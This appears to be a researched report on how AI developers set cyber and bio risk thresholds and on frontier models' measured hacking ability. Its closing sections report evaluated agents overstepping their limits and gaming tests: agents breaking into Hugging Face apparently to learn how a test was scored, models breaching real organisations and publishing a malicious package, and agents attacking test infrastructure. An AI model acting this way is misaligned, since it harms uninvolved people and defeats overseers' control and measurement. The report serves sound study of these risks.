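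Developers also had a commercial interest in this work. Anthropic said in March 2025 that planning its tests in advance helped it move "faster, not slower". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same year, OpenAI said that investing early in measurement and safeguards for dual-use abilities would let it safely release their benefits. Both companies were also arguing that they could keep building more capable models, though this doesn't make the case for early warning wrong.

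### Later accounts

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest cyber level. OpenAI also said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had published its framework "well before" models approached such abilities, as a guide for spotting progress and planning a response. The documents from 2023 support this. GPT-4 was poor at building exploits that year, and OpenAI wrote that it wanted lead time to develop safeguards.

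The later account makes the original plan look more prescient than it was. In 2026, OpenAI mentioned biological, chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement abilities. Its first framework had also given persuasion the same standing as cyber, but OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025. In 2023, OpenAI was preparing for several possible dangers without knowing which would arrive first.

In the 2026 interview, Buchanan traced the government's interest back further, to a 2016 talk in which Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency, set out the steps of an intrusion. Buchanan based a paper on the talk in 2019 or 2020, which concluded that AI could help at every step, at least in theory. He said that the Biden administration later had "high conviction" that systems like Claude Mythos Preview were coming, and that this was partly why it worked to keep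 the United States ahead in AI.

He also pointed to older attacks to explain why automation matters. NotPetya and North Korea's WannaCry, both from 2017, did so much damage partly because they spread by themselves. But automation does not guarantee success. Russian hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine by hand in 2015, but their automated attack a year later cut the power for only about an hour.

Buchanan advises Anthropic and was speaking after Mythos Preview had appeared to prove him right, so his memory of officials' confidence deserves some caution. The White House commitments confirm that cyber was a concern in 2023, but they don't record how soon anyone expected a model to carry out most of an attack.

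Other first-hand accounts include little about how companies chose to work on cyber. Mądry and Joseph explained how their companies planned to handle the risk, but neither said who had argued for including it or what evidence had persuaded the others. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has written much more about its results than about that early decision. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies until it published that trends report in December 2025. Officials and developers may therefore have seen warning signs in 2024 that the public did not.

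## What level of capability do company policies treat as dangerous in each field?

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for both biology and cyber. Anthropic sets two for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyber. In 2026 each company built a model it considered dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had a written threshold to judge its model against. Anthropic had no cyber threshold but still held its model back.

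OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's capability as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

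Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It describes catastrophic risk more loosely, as the most severe harms AI might cause, such as threatening human existence or destabilising global systems.

| Threshold | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices enough help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
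| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment with no human intervention | Develops zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems with no human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with catastrophic potential | None |
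| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a novel weapon | None |

A hardened target is one whose owners have strengthened it against attack, for example by installing fixes promptly and restricting access.

### Help for people, or action without them

OpenAI's High threshold for biology tests for uplift. It specifies a user (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), a baseline (unlimited use of the tools available in 2021) and a result (creating a known biological or chemical threat). The High threshold for cyber depends on how much of the work the model can automate, and doesn't specify a user or a baseline.

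A model can reach the Critical level in biology by helping an expert develop something as dangerous as the agents in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or by doing the whole job itself with laboratory equipment. In cyber, both routes to Critical depend on the model acting autonomously.

Fixing the baseline in 2021 has a useful effect. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some task with the tools of that year, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. Compared with the model before it, the fifth adds only two points, which might look harmless. Compared with 2021, it adds

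15% − 5% = 10 percentage points.

A company that compared each new model only with the previous one could approach a disaster through small increases in capability without ever measuring a large one. For novel weapons, Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI has since also described High cyber capability in terms of whom it would help. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework sorts cyber capability into three tiers. The top tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. The middle tier keeps the automation test from High but describes it as substantial uplift to small organisations. The earlier policy, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, does not mention small organisations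 as beneficiaries.

The two policies also set very different thresholds for harm. The newer one covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. By Buchanan's estimate, NotPetya's losses were about ten times that amount, but still far below the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The capability definitions barely changed, so a model at the middle tier could plausibly cause a disaster that meets the newer policy's threshold without coming near the older one's.

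Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, already combined the two concerns in cyber, automation and help for amateurs.

Another reason for OpenAI's High threshold in cyber is that a model that could act for a long time without direction, and could also break out of its test environment or disable monitoring, might leave the company unable to track any other danger. OpenAI therefore also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour when it uses a model that is High in cyber widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that no other category triggers this requirement. A model that is High in cyber might be dangerous even if nobody misuses it, while the danger from one that is High in biology comes mainly from malicious users.

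### Two ways to be Critical in cyber

A model reaches Critical in cyber if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. The second is that it can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

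The exploit condition concerns one part of an attack. A model could meet it without entering a company's network, moving between machines or stealing a file. The campaign condition covers the whole attack but doesn't require a zero-day. A model might meet it by combining known flaws and stolen passwords with a new way of controlling the machines it had taken over.

A model that steadily produces browser exploits could be Critical even if it sets off every alarm once it is inside a network. A model that has never found a new flaw could also be Critical if it can reach a well-guarded database by a route nobody has tried before. Software makers could do more about the first model, and network defenders more about the second.

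Several terms leave room for judgement. The definition gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened". "Without human intervention" is also imprecise, because people still build the harness, supply the tools and choose the target.

OpenAI had to make those judgements for Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) lists both conditions but does not specify which one the model met. Its summary closely follows the exploit condition, describing Astra as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The main examples were attacks Astra produced on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led assessments.

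The announcement describes no novel attack on a whole organisation, so the designation is probably based on the exploit condition. It also doesn't give the number of systems involved or explain how much the experts contributed. A browser and an operating system are important targets because so many people use them, but it is debatable whether they count as "many" critical systems. If OpenAI interpreted "many" loosely, it was being cautious, since that would put the model at Critical sooner.

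### CB-1, CB-2 and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, is similar to OpenAI's High threshold for biology. Both describe help for people with modest training. But CB-1 requires that the model help them deploy the weapon as well as create it, and that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's definition requires only that the model enable them to create a known threat. If the definitions are read literally, a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting CB-1.

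Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, and the company changed its meaning in 2026. In April, it covered models that could significantly help groups such as teams with moderate resources and expert backing to make and deploy weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged in Claude Mythos Preview's system card that, on a very literal reading, many models had already crossed the threshold because they made such teams more productive in general. The company had meant help closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert. It found that Mythos Preview fell short of that standard and said it would probably revise the text.

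Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a novel agent that would otherwise have required recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic takes "well-resourced" to mean something like a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities.

This requires more of the model than the old wording did, but the weapon now has to be only about as destructive as COVID-19, rather than far worse. The new text is clearer, and Anthropic had explained the problem openly beforehand, but it is uncomfortable for a company to interpret a threshold in its model's favour and then rewrite the threshold to match that interpretation.

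Cyber has never had such a definite place in Anthropic's policy. In May 2024, Nick Joseph described very large cyberattacks as one of the policy's red lines. Version 2.0, from October 2024, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them. Anthropic was then planning deployment safeguards aimed particularly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In March 2025, it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for automated AI research into two. Anthropic (2026) mentions no cyber threshold in its published history of these revisions.

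Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and again set no threshold for cyber. Besides CB-1 and CB-2, version 3.4 covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Hacking skill could matter to either, for instance if a model used it to sabotage the company that built it. But a model would not cross any threshold just by being exceptionally good at breaking into other people's computers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research, but none for cyber.

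The rewrite also changed what a threshold commits Anthropic to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises regular reports on at least the four dangers it lists. Adding cyber to the list would oblige Anthropic to publish an assessment of the risk and state whether a model had crossed the threshold, but would not guarantee a halt to training or deployment.

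### Why the Mythos Preview footnote matters

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, largely because of its cyber skills, and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. According to a footnote in the system card, this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic's policy for catastrophic risks therefore did not require one of the company's most cautious release decisions. Anthropic had assessed the dangers covered by the policy and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It stopped the release because of a cyber danger that fell outside the policy's thresholds.

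The decision therefore gives outsiders little basis for predicting whether Anthropic will withhold its next model. Anthropic has not stated a level of cyber capability at which it must withhold a model, or a test that a model must pass before release. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would not have broken any stated cyber threshold. A competitor that wanted to follow Anthropic's example would have to guess what level of capability justified withholding a model.

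Anthropic might reasonably reply that its judgement worked, because it noticed a danger that its thresholds did not cover and acted on it anyway. Version 3.1 of its policy, already in force that month, makes clear that it may pause work even when no rule requires it. A written threshold also does not guarantee a stricter outcome. OpenAI found that Astra had crossed its highest cyber threshold and released the model two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The advantage of a threshold is that outsiders can hold the company to it, even when caution is expensive.

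Anthropic has since based its cyber restrictions on who the user is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access, ranging from teams protecting their own systems to a small group authorised to test power grids and banking networks. The tiers do not define what level of capability is too dangerous to release.

### Did cyber advance faster than biology?

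OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level. It had not announced a Critical model in biology by then.

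Biology reached High about seven months before cyber, and cyber went from High to Critical in about another seven. The thresholds measure the two fields on different scales, so these dates do not show that cyber started behind biology and then overtook it.

The order in which models reached High in the two fields depended largely on where OpenAI set the thresholds. Its governance framework puts a model that gives material technical help to an active cyber operation using known methods in the lowest tier, and a model that gives a novice enough help to create a known biological threat in the middle tier. This is reasonable, because a known pathogen can kill many people and most known cyberattacks cannot. But as a result, models had to automate much of the work to count as High in cyber, while in biology they only had to be helpful enough. If OpenAI had defined High in cyber as meaningful help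 to novices compared with the tools of 2021, models might well have reached it before July 2025.

A demanding High threshold is also closer to Critical. Both cyber levels involve finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, but at Critical the flaws must be new, the targets harder and the model more independent. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, asked whether High was set too high in cyber and how quickly a model might move beyond it. In biology, the task changes from helping a novice with a known agent at High to helping an expert with a new one, or running the physical work without people, at Critical.

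Even if models were improving equally fast in both fields, they would probably reach the Critical level in cyber first, because a model can build and test an exploit entirely on computers, while developing a biological weapon requires physical work.

Cyber results are also easier to confirm. Testers can run an exploit to see whether it works, but no responsible company would make a novel pathogen designed by its model to find out whether it was dangerous. This could delay a Critical designation in biology, although OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Both of the first High designations were precautions of this kind, so they may have come before any model actually crossed the threshold.

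The progress in cyber is nonetheless real. OpenAI did not loosen its criteria for Astra, since the conditions it applied in September 2026 were essentially those it had published in April 2025. The commentary on that revision found that it reworded the cyber thresholds but left them essentially unchanged, and strengthened the biology ones. Scores had also risen quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Part of that gap reflects the fact that the later model was a specialised coding product.

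Anthropic's experience gives some independent support for the order at Critical. In April 2026 it judged that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself, but could not stand in for a leading weapons scientist. These are very different achievements, though. The evidence suggests that cyber capability grew fast and reached serious autonomy before biology did, but it does not establish that models were learning biology more slowly.

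### Revisions after Astra

These definitions may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined years earlier. Much of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

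OpenAI has changed how it uses its existing capability levels. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to the public. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to, so its capability level is only one part of the decision.

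OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed more general thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes one. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and on other evaluations.

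A limit of this kind would apply to a model's overall ability, so a company would not need to predict whether biology or cyber would become dangerous first. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A perplexity score would not show whether a model could break into a hardened browser, so developers would still need separate tests for specific dangers.

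## What can current models do, in tests and in real attacks?

By December 2026, the strongest models could write working attacks on a modern browser and take over a hardened simulated company network without human help. Real attackers had achieved less with AI. Most used it to prepare malware or to exploit old flaws faster and more cheaply. The damage victims had disclosed was far smaller than the catastrophes described in AI companies' policies.

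### From a crash to a working exploit

Before withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, Anthropic tested it on 35 tasks from Cybench, a public set of professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) security challenges. The model solved all of them, so the result doesn't show how far its abilities exceed those needed for the hardest task.

CyberGym is more demanding. It contains 1,507 flaws in real programs that developers have since repaired. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write code that crashes the original program but not the repaired version. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.6, a score that Anthropic corrected from 0.67. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the corrected score in its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that about 5%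 of the descriptions are too vague, and it suspects that the best models are already close to the highest possible score.

A crash shows that a flaw is real, but an attacker usually wants control of the program. Anthropic tested models on this harder step in 250 trials on the Firefox 147 browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on both Firefox and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, every model could trigger the flaws, but only the most recent ones got much further.

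The V8 test, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired flaws and divides exploiting each one into 16 steps. The last step is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any code they choose. To reach it, the model has to escape a sandbox, a barrier that keeps a bug in one web page from giving access to the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the same harness, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's developers checked the results.

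One of those exploits suggests that the model did more than repeat published work. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, had discussed a similar approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, although no description of the technique was publicly available. Its exploit was also more reliable than the public ones for that flaw, which helps an attacker who may get only one attempt.

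ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Each attempt lasts up to two hours, with the standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 through the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. If attacks through a different flaw also count, the totals are 226 and 36. The researchers who built the benchmark told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack at all. Taking the middle of that range, Mythos Preview exploited

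157 ÷ (0.65 × 898) ≈ 27%

of the flaws that anyone could have exploited, compared with 17% of the full set. It still failed on most of them.

In both tests the model received detailed information about the flaw, so the scores measure skill at exploiting flaws, not finding them. Anthropic's SCONE-bench requires models to find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. Cheng and colleagues had each model attack simulated copies of 12 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 within eight attempts each, stealing a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. The dollar figure exaggerates differences in skill, because one more success against a contract that holds a lot of money can add millions.

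### Attacks on whole networks

In AISI's independent tests, Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level CTF tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. On The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate range, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that lead to the industrial equipment, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

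AISI updated these results in May to cover a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the new figures.

| Model | The Last Ones, complete attacks | Cooling Tower, complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
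| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 6 to 3 between two equally good models in more than a third of such comparisons. GPT-5.5's result rose from 2 of 10 in AISI's earlier test to 3 of 10 in May. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that range before.

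Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also did considerably better than AISI's February trend predicted. Under that trend, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. AISI could not tell whether the improvement was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. Both models succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, so estimating a precise new doubling time would require harder ones.

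### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had matched it on several benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

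The review also explains why informed people disagreed. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the benchmarks were also too close to saturated to show a large difference, though ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out later, could show one.

The case for a sudden, large improvement in models' ability to find flaws is weaker. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in model usage to search their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Either a better model or a sudden increase in spending on searches could explain the rise. Nobody has published a comparison with an older model given the same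 budget.

There is some evidence that older tools could have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools he had already used. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, recognising a flaw that somebody has already found may be much easier than searching for it. Several AI scanners had also already checked curl, which left less for a new one to find.

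Companies in Project Glasswing were more enthusiastic. Mozilla rated the model on a par with elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. These companies had early access to the model and were judging their own projects, so their praise is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Epoch AI concluded that the practical improvement in finding flaws was probably mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. That could still save defenders a lot of work, because people have to check each report.

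On this evidence, critics are right that models' ability to find vulnerabilities has been hyped, but wrong to say the same about their ability to exploit them. The absence of a disaster since GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI had placed safeguards on its public models and criminals take time to adopt new tools.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The company did not rely on this score because the flaws were old enough that the model might have seen them in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra achieved code execution on these much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text.

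However, Astra scored only 39.0% on the new set, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary from the Italian site noze, which also reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym. Memorised solutions may account for part of the drop from 100%, but the flaws also differ. ExploitBench includes only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect allow code execution, whereas OpenAI chose its 20 for their severity and recency, so some of them may be harder to exploit, or impossible to exploit for code execution.

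During this test Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in a chain of exploits. This is better evidence of skill than the benchmark score, since the model could not have memorised exploits for flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI then had experts lead assessments of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a browser attack that began when someone opened a web file, then escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, Astra found several flaws and combined them to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. These attacks are much closer to what a real attacker needs than a captured flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark tests at the access level it gives approved defenders, so users of the standard product should not expect the same results.

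The security company Irregular also tested Astra, with more mixed results. Astra scored 100% on individual challenges in network attack (up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol) and 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation (up from 85%). On evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

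That seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. The two assessments may have used different targets or different standards for "hardened", and expert guidance could also have helped in OpenAI's tests. The flat evasion score matters because most of the other tests had little penalty for being detected. An attacker who writes excellent exploits but triggers an alarm may lose access before reaching anything valuable.

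### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

The designers of AISI's earlier ranges planted a route for the model to find. AISI planted no such route in its newest range, Zero Energy, and followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

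The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate systems of user accounts for corporate staff, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

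The model started on a separate computer with network access but no login credentials. AISI told it only to gain control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can sometimes use in place of the password itself. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

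GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. Twelve runs are too few to prove that a model always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

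These results are the best public evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack on a target that is better defended than a weak network. They also bear on the part of OpenAI's definition of Critical that covers complete campaigns, a part for which OpenAI's September announcement had offered little evidence. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical.

An error in the router's configuration made the test easier than AISI had intended. It let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this starting position as "assumed compromise". The test therefore measured what the models could do from inside the network, and gave little evidence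 of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Other omissions favoured the models. No person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small and had no real users. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, though it isn't obvious whether they would make an attack harder or easier.

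The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better harnesses or human guidance could all have improved the results, which is a good reason to treat them as a minimum estimate of the models' skill. Real attacks could still succeed less often than the test suggests, because a security team that noticed the intruder could cut it off during the 15 hours.

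Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks without help, which would not require beating the best defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

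AISI had disabled both models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary users can't simply repeat it. That protection may be temporary, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also improving, and their users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

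### How attackers use AI

The clearest public example of an AI-run attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted and reported in November 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attacker, whom Anthropic labels GTG-1002, connected the coding product Claude Code to freely available tools for testing network security. Claude then scouted targets, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and extracted data. It ran the commands itself and used the results to decide what to try next. The attacker compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

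The GTG-1002 campaign used open-source tools and a range of techniques comparable to that of dozens of less dangerous attackers, and it didn't need Mythos-level exploits. Its harness set it apart by letting one model carry an attack through many stages. The campaign took place months before any model had completed The Last Ones. A model that fails a test of full autonomy can still do a large part of a real operation when people choose the targets and set up the tools.

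Most attackers who used Claude were less ambitious. They used it mainly to prepare attacks, and much less often to make decisions inside a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 recorded actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to develop malware, while 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others in the same network. Many wanted help disguising malicious code or disabling security software.

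Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Malware development became somewhat less common, while searching for user accounts inside a network and automating data theft became more common.

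The shift is plausible, but the figures don't measure how quickly attacks as a whole are changing. Anthropic could study only attackers it had caught, and it selected accounts with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have exposed more of the serious attackers in the second half of the year. The scores also don't predict whether an attack would succeed. Because they give heavy weight to activities such as lateral movement, the scoring method partly explains why accounts using AI for lateral movement scored higher than average.

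Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. This fits the old worry that AI would let less capable people attempt more serious attacks. It doesn't prove that AI caused the weak correlation, because Anthropic had no comparison group of similar attackers working without Claude.

### Attacks by developers' own agents

In 2026, some intrusions began without any malicious user. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents appear to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Astra was not involved.

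Unlike a simulated range, the target in this incident was a functioning company, Hugging Face, whose defences nobody had arranged for the test. The agents got in but did not go unnoticed, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. Most benchmark runs use a single agent rather than such a large group, so the break-in doesn't show what one copy of the model could have achieved alone.

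OpenAI later built a test that gave models a similar opportunity. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra, the more capable model, never attempted it in this test.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Publishing malicious code can spread harm beyond the original target, because people with no connection to the developer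 may install and run it.

In August, AISI reported a similar incident. It had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these actions as sustained and outside the agents' task. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were responsible. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. It ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

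The known harm from these incidents is limited and consists mainly of unauthorised access and the cost of investigating and cleaning up. The incidents are still important evidence of capability, because each one shows a model acting against a live system whose owner had not agreed to take part.

### The attacks of late 2026

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says organisations in several sectors encountered "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a model to ordinary hacking tools. Attackers used them to probe internet-facing systems automatically, and some attacks caused downtime or gave the attackers a foothold. The NCSC stressed that the weaknesses were not new and that ordinary attackers could already have exploited them. The frameworks made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

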